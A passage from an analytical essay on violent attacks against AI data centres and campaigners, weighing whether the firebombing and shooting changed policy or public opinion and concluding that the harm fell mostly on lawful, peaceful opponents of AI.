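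Lubrano's reasoning is plausible, because people who think peaceful protest is hopeless have less reason to stay peaceful. If a resident who speaks against a data centre at a public meeting ends up in a police bulletin, an extremist can tell them that the authorities were never going to listen. But Lubrano doesn't measure how often this happens, and some repression does reduce violence, as the arrests of Earth Liberation Front members seem to have done. Those members had committed arson, however, and Lubrano objects to surveillance of people who haven't.

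It would be a mistake for an attacker to provoke repression in the hope of building a movement from the extremists it produces. Those recruits would be angry and frightened people who had given up on politics, which a treaty depends on. Provoking repression would also make protest riskier for the peaceful majority, who never agreed to be used in this way.

### Whether any policy changed

No government is known to have restricted AI because of the attacks. Opponents of data centres were already winning without violence. Local resistance blocked or delayed 20 projects worth $98 billion between April and June 2025, according to Fortune's article on anti-AI sentiment. The shooting in Indianapolis did not change who sat on the council there. In the same week, a town of 12,000 people near St. Louis voted out all the incumbents on its council after they had approved a data centre, and the new members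 can change the town's policy.

The attacks also do not seem to have stopped politicians from acting on the risk of extinction, as some campaigners had feared they would. Sanders and Casar introduced their bill to ban superintelligence five months after the firebombing, and the British prime minister called for an international agreement in November. This counts against the most pessimistic predictions of a backfire, but it doesn't show that the firebombing helped. Politicians may have taken more interest because AI was improving quickly, or because researchers such as Jacob Coxon were resigning in public.

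Public opinion is no easier to interpret. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reported in May that the share of Americans with a negative view of AI had risen from 34 per cent to just over 50 per cent in three years, according to YouGov. Most of that period came before the attacks. The figure also measures opinion of AI, not of the people who campaign against it, and the two can move in different directions. Researchers in Barcelona happened to be conducting a survey when the riots began there, but nobody was surveying opinion of AI campaigners when the firebomb landed, so any loss of support for a treaty may have gone unmeasured.

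The visible harm so far has fallen mostly on lawful campaigners. They have had to answer for a crime they condemned, and police and companies now have a better reason to watch them. An attacker could claim to have gained little more than a few weeks of publicity.
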